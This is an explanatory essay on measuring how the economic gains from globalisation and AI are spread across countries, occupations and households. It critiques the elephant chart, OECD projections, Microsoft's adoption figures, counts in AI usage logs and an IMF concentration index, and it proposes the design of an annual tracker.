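Milanovic and the economist Christoph Lakner drew the best-known chart of who gained from globalisation. It ranks the world's people by income in 1988 and again in 2008, and plots how much income grew at each rank. The curve looks like an elephant with a raised trunk.

In the early version in *Global Income Inequality in Numbers*, income grew by about 80 percent at the middle of the world distribution, where many Chinese and Indians were, and by more than 60 percent for the top 1 percent. It hardly grew between the 75th and 90th percentiles. Many commentators concluded that globalisation had left the lower middle classes of rich countries behind.

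Adam Corlett of the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, challenged that reading in 2016. The chart compares ranks, so the people at the 80th percentile in 2008 might not have come from the same countries as those in 1988. Corlett showed that two changes in who was counted had altered the chart's shape. The surveys covered more countries in 2008 than in 1988, and population had grown faster in poor countries than in rich ones.

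A small example shows how much this can matter. Five people in a poor country earn 10 each, and five people in a rich country earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. Five more people are then born in the poor country and grow up to earn 10 each. Nobody else's income changes.

| Part of the world's population | Average income before | Average income after | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest fifth | 55 | 50 | −9% |
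| Second-richest fifth | 35 | 20 | −43% |
| Middle fifth | 15 | 10 | −33% |

The newcomers at the bottom have pushed everyone else up the ranking, so people who used to be in the middle now count as well off. That is the only reason the second-richest fifth seems to have become much poorer. The result would be the same if the five newcomers had been alive all along but their country had begun its household survey only in the later year.

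Milanovic reports that between 1988 and 2008 the number of countries with surveys rose from 103 to 116, and that the share of Africa's population they covered rose from 48 to 75 percent.

Corlett also traced much of the weak growth near the top to Japan and to the collapse of former communist countries' economies after 1988. That means less of it can be explained by what happened to workers in countries such as the United States. Milanovic had likewise written in his own article that the group with no gains included many people from former communist countries and Latin America.

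Lakner and Milanovic defended the overall pattern. Their paper had also followed each tenth of each country's population between the two years, which removes the effects of new surveys and uneven population growth. Of the fastest-growing groups, 90 percent were in Asia, while almost 90 percent of the slowest were in mature economies. This is good evidence that middle-income people in Asia gained on middle-income people in rich countries. It doesn't settle how much of the weak growth came from Japan and eastern Europe, or how much globalisation contributed.

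Anyone who draws a similar chart for AI, say from 2022 to 2032, should keep the same countries in both years and follow each tenth of each country's population separately. Otherwise, population growth in Africa could make it look as if AI had hurt people in the upper middle of the world distribution.

### Which countries are likely to gain from AI

No one has yet measured AI's effect on the income of every country, but economists at the OECD and Harvard have projected it. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, begin with each sector of each economy:

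productivity gain = gain per task × share of tasks exposed to AI × rise in adoption

The calculation uses a productivity gain of 30 percent per task, based on experiments with tasks such as customer service and writing. In a sector where AI can help with half of all tasks and the share of firms using it rises by 40 percentage points, productivity would grow by 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40, or 6 percent, over the decade.

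These gains then go into a model of trade between 76 countries. When a sector becomes more productive, its prices fall, which benefits its customers at home and abroad but takes sales from its foreign competitors. The model calculates each country's real income per person, meaning income divided by the cost of living.

In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to the growth of real income per person in OECD countries. Over ten years, that adds up to between about 1 percent and 10 percent. Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom of the range, while Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States are near the top because they have large financial and technology sectors and their firms adopt AI faster.

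Cheaper imports spread some of the gains from AI across countries, providing up to half of the total gain in central and eastern Europe and more than half in some Latin American countries. But a country gains little if it doesn't adopt AI itself. When Filippucci and colleagues assumed that one country at a time adopted no AI while all the others did, the typical OECD country gained only 0.03 points a year. Its firms became less competitive, which nearly cancelled the benefit of cheaper imports. Britain and Israel, which export a lot of finance and technology services, lost about 0.2 points a year from weaker competitiveness alone.

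Filippucci and colleagues expect AI to widen income gaps within the OECD, because richer members tend to gain more. That conclusion treats each country as one observation, and the OECD includes neither China nor India. The projections for those two countries depend on an assumed adoption rate. The researchers' method for filling in missing adoption rates gives very low figures for both, and implies that only 0.04 percent of Indian firms use AI intensively in their core business. Several less formal surveys suggest that adoption in both countries is about 50 percent higher than in the United States. The researchers use the higher figure for most of their results.

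The next table shows how far US income would pull ahead over ten years because of AI, using the top of each country's range across the three scenarios. The US figure is 1.2 points a year. Populations are rounded.

| Country | Population | Extra growth a year from AI | Rise in US income relative to this country's |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,410 million | 1.0 points | 2% |
| India | 1,450 million | 1.0 points | 2% |
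| Indonesia | 280 million | 0.25 points | 10% |
| Mexico | 130 million | 0.2 points | 10% |
| South Africa | 60 million | 0.25 points | 10% |
| Colombia | 50 million | 0.2 points | 10% |
| Average, each country counting once | | | 7% |
| Average, weighted by population | | | 3% |

Counting countries, AI leaves four of the six well behind. Counting people, 85 percent of them live in countries that almost keep up. If adoption in China and India is really so low that they gain no more than Indonesia, both averages rise to about 10 percent. The projection for the average person in these countries therefore depends heavily on two adoption rates that nobody has measured well. (These are relative gaps. The gap in dollars would widen in every case.)

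The projections are rough for other reasons too. The adoption rates for Latin America also come from a statistical model instead of surveys. They are percentages of firms, and since large firms adopt AI more often than small ones, the share of output that AI affects is probably larger than the share of firms that use it. The estimates of which tasks AI can help with are based on what language models could do in 2023, so they are probably too low now. The model behind the projections gives each country a single representative household, so, like Concept 2, it gives the same result whether everyone shares a gain or one resident gets all of it.

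### Adoption rates per person

Microsoft publishes the most widely cited figures on AI use by country. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. The 2025 figures come from its *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026). The early 2026 figures come from its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and the companion article, *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (Microsoft, 2026). The latest figures come from a Chinese news report on Microsoft's data, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The "Global North" is roughly the world's richer countries.

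| Period | Global North | Global South | World | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes a widening divide and says that adoption grew nearly twice as fast in the North as in the South during 2025. That is true in percentage points (1.8 against 1.0), but in relative terms adoption grew by about 8 percent in both. The gap in percentage points has widened in every period, while the ratio between the two adoption rates has barely changed.

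The table also shows that Microsoft's world figure gives the North about a fifth of the weight, roughly its share of the world's working-age population. The world figure is 18.8 percent, whereas a simple average of the two regional figures, 28.8 and 16.2 percent, would be 22.5 percent.

With those weights, we can count users instead of comparing rates. About two-thirds of the people who used AI in the second quarter of 2026 lived in the Global South, as did about two-thirds of the users added since the first half of 2025. The gap between North and South is also widening, which is consistent with these counts because the gap measures a person's chance of using AI rather than where users live.

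National rankings of AI adoption count each country once. The United Arab Emirates led in early 2026 at 70.1 percent and the United States came 21st at 31.3 percent, though the United States has roughly ten times as many users. The ranking is useful for judging a government's record, but a country's rise in rank is a poor measure of how many people gained access. Microsoft now tracks 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026), and most of the world's people live in a small minority of them.

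Some samples have equal weighting built in. For *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) studied 2024 conversations with Microsoft's free chatbot, taking up to 250 users from each of 227 countries and territories so that large countries would not dominate the sample. They report that schoolwork was the main use for most users in 66.7 percent of countries. India and Iceland count equally in that figure, so it doesn't show that schoolwork was the main use for two-thirds of users worldwide. Similarly, 67.6 percent of sampled users had at least one conversation about leisure, but the share among all users could differ. To describe users worldwide, an analyst would have to weight each country's results by its number of users.

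Daepp and Slaughter also cite an estimate that low-income countries accounted for less than 1 percent of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024. Somewhat less than a tenth of the world's people live in those countries, so their share of visits was far below their share of population. Their share of users may differ, however, because one person can make many visits.

Microsoft's rates are estimates too. It has no worldwide survey, so it starts from data on the use of its own products and adjusts for differences between countries, such as which operating systems and devices people use. US data suggest that the resulting rates may be too low. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, 45 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026. Roughly 72 percent of working-age Americans have a job, so those users alone would be about 32 percent of the working-age population.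 Microsoft's US estimate for all uses in the same quarter was 33.0 percent, which leaves only about one percentage point for students, retired people under 65 and anyone who uses a chatbot only at home.

An error of the same proportion everywhere would not affect the ratio between North and South. But Microsoft's data may well be less complete where people mostly use phones, which is more common in poor countries. If so, the true gap is smaller than the published one. The reporting period also changed from half a year to a quarter, which gives people less time to count as users, so growth between 2025 and 2026 is probably a little faster than it looks.

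### Output produced in a country and income received there

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what people and firms produce inside a country. Gross national income adds what residents receive from abroad, such as wages and profits, and subtracts what foreigners receive from inside the country. When foreign companies own much of an economy, GDP can be much larger than national income. Irish GDP includes the profits of many American technology and drug companies. Ireland's statistics office publishes a modified measure of national income that has recently been little more than half of GDP.

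Suppose a foreign-owned company uses AI to raise the sales of its local branch by $100 million.

| Where the money goes | Amount | Adds to GDP | Adds to national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees to an AI supplier in another country | $20 million | $0 | $0 |
| Higher pay for local staff | $25 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Taxes to the local government | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
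| Profit for the foreign parent company | $50 million | $50 million | $0 |
| Total | $100 million | $80 million | $30 million |

Local GDP excludes the supplier's fees, because they pay for an import, but includes the parent's profit, which belongs to people elsewhere. An analyst who used GDP per person would credit residents with more than two and a half times what they received. GDP would understate the gain in the parent's country, where national income rises by $50 million with no change in output.

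*AI Meets Trade* only partly deals with this problem. Filippucci and colleagues measure real income instead of GDP, but the two differ in their model only because of changes in import and export prices. They don't trace profits to foreign owners. They also leave out the profits of companies that make AI, because they assume competition will force those companies to pass the gains on to customers. If a few suppliers can keep their prices high, the countries whose residents own them will gain more than the model projects, and the countries that only buy AI will gain less.

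A country's national income leaves out some of what its residents gain from owning foreign shares. If a Dutch pension fund owns a small stake in an American AI company, the dividends it receives count towards Dutch national income. Profits that the company keeps count towards American national income, even though part of them belongs to Dutch savers. A rise in the share price counts towards neither country's income, so an analyst who wants to include it needs data on each country's foreign assets.

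## Read AI usage logs as counts of conversations, not people

AI companies publish statistics based on what people type into their chatbots. These logs record in detail the tasks people bring to AI, but they count messages or conversations rather than people. Rijo (2026), in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, reports that decisions made up 21.6 percent of US work requests. A reader could easily mistake that for the percentage of workers who use ChatGPT to make decisions.

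Suppose nine people each have one chatbot conversation about an email, and a programmer has 91 conversations about code. Software accounts for 91 percent of the conversations but only 10 percent of the users. If the programmer then doubles their conversations, software's share rises to 95 percent, although nobody new has started using AI.

Messages and conversations are also different units. In its June report on Claude usage, Anthropic (2026) found that when people used Claude to write blog posts and articles, the median ordinary chat had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median session in Claude Code, which works more independently, had one human prompt. Each counts as one conversation, but the chat contains 13 times as many user messages.

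AI use seems to favour well-paid work more when an analyst counts messages or tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) than when the analyst counts conversations. Anthropic sorted work conversations into three groups with equal numbers of conversations, based on the wage of the occupation that typically does the task. A typical conversation in the top group had 1.53 times as many turns as one in the bottom group and used 2.07 times as many tokens.

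### From a conversation to a worker

Anthropic's *Economic Index* is a series of reports and datasets on how people use Claude. Each of the first five releases sampled about a million conversations. Anthropic produces its measures by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts (Anthropic, January 2026). Claude matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations and the work they involve. Each O*NET task belongs to one occupation, so the match also links the conversation to that occupation.

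To say who gained, an analyst has to convert these counts several times, and each conversion needs an assumption.

| Conversion | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation to task | Each conversation is about one task | Many cover several |
| Task to occupation | The user has the occupation that usually does the task | A salesperson asks for help with code |
| Conversation to country | The user lives where the connection appears to come from | The user is travelling or hides their location |
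| Conversation to hours | Claude's estimate of the time saved is right | Nobody timed the work |
| Conversations to people | Everyone has about the same number of conversations | A few heavy users have most of them |

The second assumption often fails. Managers made up 23 percent of about 9,700 Claude users in an Anthropic survey, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions. Managers probably use Claude mostly for other kinds of work.

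Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, tested the assumption more directly, because they knew users' self-reported occupations. They classified more than 800,000 work messages from US ChatGPT users in eight occupation groups, such as sales, design and engineering. Of these messages, 61.5 percent concerned generic tasks such as writing emails, 21.8 percent concerned the user's own occupation and 16.8 percent concerned another occupation. So 43.5 percent of the occupation-specific messages concerned an occupation other than the user's. For designers the figure was 75 percent. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) adds that some of these tasks from other occupations become a regular part of how people use AI.

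Anthropic's method would assign many of those generic emails to a particular occupation. Bick and colleagues, who survey workers directly, find the opposite error in measures based on chat logs, which tend to put too many chats into generic activities that span many occupations.

Anthropic classed about 35 percent of weekday conversations and almost half of weekend conversations as personal in spring 2026. Yet fewer than 5 percent of classified conversations in the February sample had no matching job task, so the method must have assigned much private use to occupations. One of its tasks is "assist students with coursework", so a student who asks for help with homework can appear in the data as a teacher saving time.

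### A concentration index for occupations

*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen 2026), an IMF working paper, uses the first five releases of the index to examine whether AI saves more time in high-paid occupations. The releases run from January 2025 to February 2026, and the last three include data by country.

For each task, they multiply the number of conversations by the hours that Claude estimates AI saves in each one. They add up the hours within nine broad occupation groups, such as professionals and clerical workers, and rank the groups by their average wage in each country. Their concentration index is

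index = (2 / μ) × sum of gₛ(Rₛ − ½)eₛ

Here gₛ is occupation group s's share of all hours saved, and eₛ is its share of workers. Rₛ is the position, from 0 to 1, of the middle of group s in a line of all workers running from the lowest-paid group to the highest-paid. μ is the sum of gₛeₛ. The index is positive when the hours saved tilt towards high-paid occupations and negative when they tilt towards low-paid ones.

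Fan and Nguyen give a case with three occupations, each with a third of the workers.

| Occupation, from lowest-paid | Share of workers (e) | Position (R) | Share of hours saved (g) | g(R − ½)e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food service | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.10 | −0.011 |
| Administration | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Software | 1/3 | 5/6 | 0.70 | 0.078 |

The last column adds up to 0.067. Since μ is 1/3, the index is 6 × 0.067, or 0.4.

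The formula is wrong when occupations differ in size. gₛ is already a share of the total, so multiplying it by eₛ counts employment twice. Suppose a low-paid occupation has 80 percent of the workers and 80 percent of the hours saved, and a high-paid one has 20 percent of each. The index should be 0, but the formula gives −0.14. Using 2 × the sum of gₛ(Rₛ − ½) instead fixes this.

The published value for the United States is 0.49, and the corrected formula gives 0.44. The table shows where it comes from.

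| US occupation group, from lowest-paid | Share of workers | Share of hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Six groups, including service, clerical and craft workers | 47.7% | 10.7% |
| Technicians | 17.4% | 0.0% |
| Professionals | 23.2% | 83.6% |
| Managers | 11.7% | 5.7% |

The index for Tanzania is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. Fan and Nguyen conclude that AI's gains are spread relatively broadly in the United States but go almost entirely to the top of the wage distribution in Tanzania.

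That reading exaggerates how widely AI has spread in the United States. If American professionals received every hour saved, the index would be only 0.53, because they are almost a quarter of all workers and managers rank above them. In Tanzania, where professionals are fewer than 5 percent of workers, the same pattern would give an index close to 1. Most of the difference between the two countries therefore comes from the share of workers who are professionals. The difference shows that a smaller share of Tanzania's workforce does the kind of work people bring to Claude, but not that Americans use Claude for a much wider range of work.

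The index is also sensitive to errors in identifying users' occupations. If a fifth of the hours that the US data assign to professionals actually went to managers, the index would rise from 0.49 to 0.52 under the published formula. If those hours went to service and sales workers, it would fall to 0.34. The findings on managers and on work outside people's own occupations suggest that both errors occur, so the figure of 0.49 could be too high or too low.

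### Nine groups and one company's users

Professionals include software developers, teachers and nurses. If only the developers saved time, the index would be the same as if all professionals did. In the US figure, technicians also show no savings, because the American job classification places work such as IT support among the professions. Fan and Nguyen note that this makes gains look slightly more unequal than they are.

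The data cover only Claude's consumer service and exclude China, where Anthropic doesn't operate. Computer and mathematical workers made up about 30 percent of respondents in Anthropic's survey, compared with 4 percent of US workers, and only 12 percent of respondents were women. The survey doesn't represent all Claude users, but it suggests that they differ greatly from the workforce. As Fan and Nguyen acknowledge, concentration may appear to fall just because Claude is attracting a wider range of users. The data also leave out businesses that connect to Claude through their own software. About half of that traffic concerns computing, so including it would probably raise the index.

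Small samples create another problem because Anthropic protects privacy by hiding a task in a country's data when too few conversations there involve it. In the February sample, about 208,000 conversations had a task in the worldwide data but not in the data for their own country. Suppose a country has 300 conversations, of which 100 concern one software task and the rest are scattered over 150 others. If only the software task is common enough to publish, AI use there will seem to consist entirely of software work. Fan and Nguyen assume that the hidden conversations resemble the visible ones, which is unlikely because the hidden tasks are the rare ones. Countries with few Claude users are often poor, so this rule may explain some of the extreme concentration of AI use in a few tasks in poor countries.

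Each sample also covers only one week. Anthropic reports that requests about tax were eight times as common on April 14, 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A sample from that week would have contained an unusually high number of accounting tasks. The country data come from August, November and February. Most schools and universities in the northern hemisphere are on holiday in early August and teaching in November, so an increase in coursework could raise the professionals' share between the first two samples.

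### What "53 of 110 countries" leaves out

Fan and Nguyen report that concentration fell in 32 of 108 countries between August and November 2025, and in 53 of 110 between November and February. In about a third of countries it didn't change, because every classified conversation belonged to a single occupation group. Falls were therefore more common among countries where concentration could change than among all countries. Of the 61 countries with their own wage data and any change over the two periods, concentration fell in 43 in the second period.

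But this counts every country once and treats all falls alike, however small. Weighting by population could change the result a lot, mainly because of India. About 6.8 billion people live outside China, so India's 1.45 billion are at least a fifth of the sample's population. Moving India from "rising" to "falling" would change the count by one country in 110, but it would raise the share of people living in countries with falling concentration by at least 21 percentage points.

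A population-weighted figure would show how many people live in countries where the mix of conversations moved towards lower-paid work, but it still wouldn't show how many people gained.

### The $2.7 trillion estimate

Fan and Nguyen also estimate that AI saves labour worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of the combined GDP of 86 countries. They multiply the number of conversations by the hours saved in each and by the local hourly wage. Their worked example, the task "modify existing software", uses US wages for the whole world.

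| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of Claude conversations | 4.276% |
| Multiply by 800 million AI conversations a week | 34.2 million conversations |
| Multiply by 3.24 hours saved in each | 110.8 million hours |
| Multiply by $50.89 an hour | $5.64 billion a week |
| Multiply by 52 weeks | $293 billion a year |

Fan and Nguyen's figure of 800 million conversations a week is an estimate. They start with an outside estimate that 18.9 million people visit Claude's website each month. They assume that half of these people use Claude on any given day and have three conversations each, which gives about 200 million conversations a week. They then assume that Claude has 25 percent of all professional AI conversations, and divide by 0.25 to get about 800 million.

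Both steps could be far off. The assumption that half of monthly users are active each day is at the top of a typical range of 30 to 50 percent. At 30 percent, Claude would have about 120 million conversations a week, fewer than in the paper's most cautious scenario. The 25 percent comes mostly from Claude's position among businesses, but the conversations come from its consumer service. Claude's share of visits to chatbot websites is 3 to 4 percent. Dividing by that share instead would give a saving of roughly $17 trillion to $23 trillion, which is too large to believe.

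The published range runs from $1.6 trillion, assuming 150 million Claude conversations and a 35 percent share, to $6.1 trillion, assuming 250 million and 15 percent. The appendix calculates this range around a central value of $2.9 trillion. Around $2.7 trillion, it would be about $1.4 trillion to $5.6 trillion. The assumptions about conversations and share don't affect the concentration index, which depends only on how the hours are divided.

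The range doesn't allow for errors in the hours. Fan and Nguyen tested these separately by using the ends of Anthropic's confidence intervals, and the total stayed between $2.5 trillion and $2.9 trillion. But those intervals don't cover the possibility that Claude consistently overestimates how long people take without it. The total also values a student's homework or a private medical question as if it replaced paid work. Executives in the four-country survey reported tiny gains in sales per employee, which is a different measure but another reason to doubt that AI has already saved firms labour on this scale.

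The estimate rises from $1.2 trillion in August 2025 to $2.7 trillion in February 2026, mostly because visits to Claude's website almost doubled. Fan and Nguyen assume that use of all AI services grew at the same rate. If users were switching to Claude from its competitors, total use grew more slowly than that.

High-income countries account for 96 percent of the total, measured in dollars at local wages. An hour saved where pay is $5 therefore counts a tenth as much as one saved where pay is $50. Counting hours instead would give poorer countries a larger share.

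### What the newest usage reports count

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers messages from accounts that individuals manage. It excludes business plans and the coding product Codex, so it probably understates business and technical use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) adds data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, so readers don't have to assume that each user has an occupation matching the activity. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), from December, reports that business users' requests to large reasoning models tripled in seven months. That could mean more users, more requests from each user or both.

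| Source | What counts as one | Whose use it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and Nguyen, July 2026 | Conversation | Claude's consumer service |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Conversation, or person in the survey | Claude's consumer, coding and developer products |
| Chin and Richmond, July 2026 | Work message | US ChatGPT users in eight occupation groups |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Message | Individual ChatGPT accounts |
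| OpenAI, December 2026 | Request | Business users of reasoning models |

The two companies also seem to disagree about whether countries are catching up, but both can be right because their figures cover different services and months. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) describes a narrowing adoption gap in the second quarter of 2026, with faster growth in parts of Latin America, Africa and Oceania. PPC Land reports that the top 20 countries' share of population-adjusted Claude usage rose from 45 percent in November 2025 to 48 percent in February 2026.

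OpenAI's main evidence that the gap is closing is a map of changes in countries' rank by messages per person, but ranks don't measure the size of a gap. Suppose three countries send 10, 11 and 100 messages per person. If the first rises to 12 and the third to 150, the first moves up a place while falling further behind the leader.

The denominators differ too. OpenAI divides usage by total population, according to the guide to the first version of its data, while Anthropic compares usage with the working-age population. In a country where half the people are children, usage per working-age adult can be twice usage per person.

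OpenAI also describes growing adoption among people over 35, but it measures their share of messages. That share could grow if existing users over 35 each sent more messages, even if nobody over 35 started using ChatGPT.

### Why novices can gain most when use tilts to high-paid jobs

Experiments often find that AI helps less skilled workers most. Fan and Nguyen cite a study of a call centre in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent on average, with the largest gains among less experienced and lower-skilled agents. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang, ChatGPT cut the time people spent on writing tasks by 40 percent and helped weaker writers most.

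These results are consistent with a positive concentration index, because they compare workers who do the same job, while the index compares occupations. In the next table, AI saves more time for the less experienced worker in each of two occupations.

| Worker | Pay | Hours saved a week |
|---|---|---|
| New support agent | $36,000 | 3 |
| Experienced support agent | $44,000 | 1 |
| Junior programmer | $90,000 | 12 |
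| Senior programmer | $110,000 | 8 |

Programmers are half of the workers but receive 20 of the 24 hours saved, so the index between the two occupations is 0.33. Within each occupation, less experienced workers gain more, so the index is −0.25 for support agents and −0.10 for programmers. Ranking all four workers individually gives 0.27, which is lower than the index between occupations because it includes these differences within each occupation.

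The time AI saves plausibly differs a lot between occupations. Claude estimates that a conversation about modifying software saves 3.24 hours, while one that answers a customer's question saves 0.29 hours. Even if AI helps new support agents far more than experienced ones, programmers may still save more time than either group.

The experiments also give AI to people who might not have chosen it. Bick and colleagues found that in most occupations, fewer than half of workers use generative AI. If experienced workers are more likely to use it, they could get most of the time saved in an occupation even though a novice would gain more from using it, and neither the experiments nor the index would show this.

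Workers who save the most time also don't necessarily get a raise. In Anthropic's survey, people in their first year of work thought AI could do a share of their tasks about 10 percentage points larger than people with at least 15 years' experience did. Early-career workers were also the most worried about losing their jobs. Fan and Nguyen suggest that AI at first widened inequality in the labour market, but their index measures hours saved, not changes in pay.

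## Set up a tracker and check a published claim

A tracker that reports on the gains from AI every year needs definitions before it has results. Most of them fit into one sentence with blanks:

> ___ percent of [the gain] went to ___ percent of [the units], ranked by [a variable] and weighted by [a rule], between [one date] and [another].

An invented example is "Between 2024 and 2026, 60 percent of the rise in pay due to AI went to the best-paid 20 percent of workers, ranked by their 2024 pay, with each worker counted once." The blanks also help you check other people's claims. PwC reports that a fifth of companies take 74 percent of the returns from AI, which gives both percentages and the unit, but not the weight.

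### Keep people where they started

The tracker should rank people by their position at the starting date and keep them in the household and firm they belonged to then. Otherwise, the groups it compares will change as people move or lose their jobs.

Suppose a couple share their income equally in 2024 and separate in 2025, and AI then raises one partner's pay by $20,000. Grouping people by their 2024 households gives each partner a gain of $10,000. Grouping them by their 2026 households gives one partner $20,000 and the other nothing. The second result better reflects how they now live, but it mixes the effect of AI with that of the separation, so it should only supplement the main result. The starting households also match people's current living arrangements less well each year, so the tracker should begin a new comparison every few years.

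For firms, the rule keeps laid-off workers in the results of the employer that let them go, with pay of zero if they haven't found other work. People who enter the workforce after the starting date have no starting pay to rank them by, so they need a separate group. Leaving them out would hide any effect of AI on people looking for a first job.

### Choose a main unit and test the others

The tracker's main unit depends on which gain is being measured. For pay it is the individual worker, and for living standards it is the person, with income combined within the household. The tracker should include the reason for this choice, results for a few alternative units, and a list of the conclusions that hold for every unit.

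In an invented example, AI raises the combined pay of six workers by $20,000.

| Worker | Lives with | Pay at the start | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| B | A | $30,000 | $0 |
| C | D | $55,000 | $2,000 |
| D | C | $45,000 | $0 |
| E | Nobody | $70,000 | $6,000 |
| F | Nobody | $40,000 | $2,000 |

The next table gives the share of the gain that goes to the two best-off and the two worst-off people. The household versions assume an equal split.

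| Ranking | Best-off third | Worst-off third |
|---|---|---|
| Own pay | 80% | 10% |
| Household income divided by the square root of household size | 50% | 40% |
| Household income per person | 55% | 15% |

The best-off third receives at least half of the gain in every version, so that conclusion holds. A claim that the worst-off third got less than its share does not hold in every version, because E, who lives alone on $70,000, ranks just below C and D on the square-root scale. It would be accurate to report that the best-off third received 50 to 80 percent of the gain and that the result for the worst-off third depends on the method.

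### A model table

The table below is a tracker for four kinds of gain. For time saved, it uses an existing survey from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, in which Bick, Blandin and Deming ask workers how many more hours they would have needed without AI and report the hours saved as a share of all hours worked.

| | Pay | Living standards | Time saved at work | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
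| Unit | Worker, including those who lost their jobs | Person | Worker | Household |
| Weight | One per worker | One per household member | Hours worked | One per household |
| Size adjustment | None | Square root of household size | None | None |
| Ranked by | Own pay at the start | Size-adjusted income after tax at the start | Own pay at the start | Wealth in each year |
| Data source | Employers' wage records matched to a survey of AI use | Tax and benefit records matched to a household survey | Bick and colleagues | Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts |
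| Alternative to publish | Couples' pay split equally | Income per person | Share of workers who save any time | Wealth per adult |

The wealth column breaks the rule about starting positions because the Federal Reserve's accounts compare wealth ranks and don't follow the same households over time. The tracker should print this warning next to the result.

### The records that a tracker needs to link

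To measure gains in pay and living standards together, an analyst needs four kinds of record about the same people. An employer record shows whether the firm uses AI, and a wage record shows whose pay changed. A household record shows who else lives with each worker and what they earn. A tax return adds dividends, business profits and taxes.

Some official systems link part of this chain. The Census Bureau's Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics programme matches workers to employers. Its public tables mainly help people study where workers live and work. The bureau's *Tip Sheet Number 16* (2026), for example, advertises a planning webinar on this use. The programme's wage records don't show whether a firm uses AI or what its workers earn from investments.

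The bureau also runs the Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey (HTOPS), a frequent survey on topics that now include AI. According to the Census Bureau's *Supporting Statement A*, the bureau draws the households from its master address list, so it can link their answers to government records.

The Nordic countries come closest to the full chain because their tax, address and employment registers use one identity number per resident. In Denmark, the economists Humlum and Vestergaard matched such registers to a survey about ChatGPT. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?* (Ford and Ford, 2026) mentions that the survey covered 100,000 workers in occupations exposed to AI.

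Privacy limits what an agency can publish from linked records. If a table shows that one surgeon in a small county earned $900,000, the neighbours know who it is. Agencies used to handle some of these cases with noise infusion, which changes published figures slightly at random. Brookings' *What's the noise?* explains that such methods have become more important because computing power and AI make it easier to reconstruct confidential records from published tables.

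In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce restricted these methods at the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The Tax Policy Center's *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* reports that the order bars noise infusion but still allows suppression (omitting figures) and coarsening (merging categories). A tracker could therefore lack figures for small occupations, and its top income group could be too broad to show who gained most.

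The Department of Commerce's order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), covers what the agencies publish and exempts certain data they share with each other, so they could still link records internally and then publish only a small table.

Some data users object to the order. The Association of Public Data Users expects it to result in less privacy, less usable data or both, and says it has delayed American Community Survey data indefinitely (*Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)*, 2026). Census Bureau leaders took questions about the order for more than an hour at a statisticians' conference in August. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access and Confidentiality*, calls that session the fullest public account so far of how the bureau will carry out the order.

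Cost is the other obstacle. The bureau hoped to have 36,748 households in its HTOPS panel in 2025 but recruited only 29,213. About a quarter of those, 7,485, answered the June survey, even though respondents earned $5 for each completed questionnaire. Dividing them by seven income brackets, four household sizes and nine occupation groups would leave an average of 30 people in each cell, too few for a useful estimate. The Census Project's *August 2026 Census Project Update* (2026) also describes falling response rates in the larger American Community Survey and a federal budget that depended on stopgap funding.

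Records can replace some survey questions, but people may object to having their records linked. In September 2025, the bureau asked panel members whether they favoured combining government data on jobs, earnings and benefits.

### One headline measure or several

A single headline measure is easy to remember and compare over time. It also makes it harder for a government or company to switch to a flattering figure when the usual one looks bad. If a tracker publishes ten measures with equal prominence, readers can quote whichever one they like.

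But no single measure covers all the gains. Pay could become more equal while rising share prices make wealth less equal, and an index that combined the two with arbitrary weights would hide both changes. The choice of unit can also change the conclusion for some groups but not others, as it did for the worst-off third above.

The greatest risk is choosing the unit after seeing the results. Four units, two weights, three size adjustments and two definitions of income allow up to 48 versions of the same statistic. Suppose AI has had no effect, and each version has a 5 percent chance of showing one by accident. If ten versions were independent, the chance that at least one showed an effect would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Versions based on the same data tend to give similar results, so the true chance is lower, but an analyst who tries them all and reports the most striking one can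 still mislead people without falsifying anything.

The best compromise is to name one headline measure and two or three alternatives for each kind of gain before collecting the data. If a definition later changes, the old and new versions should appear side by side for at least a year. US poverty statistics already work roughly this way. The Census Bureau scheduled its official and supplemental poverty rates for release on the same day in September 2026, so readers could see whether a change appeared in both.

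### Checking a claim about AI use by income

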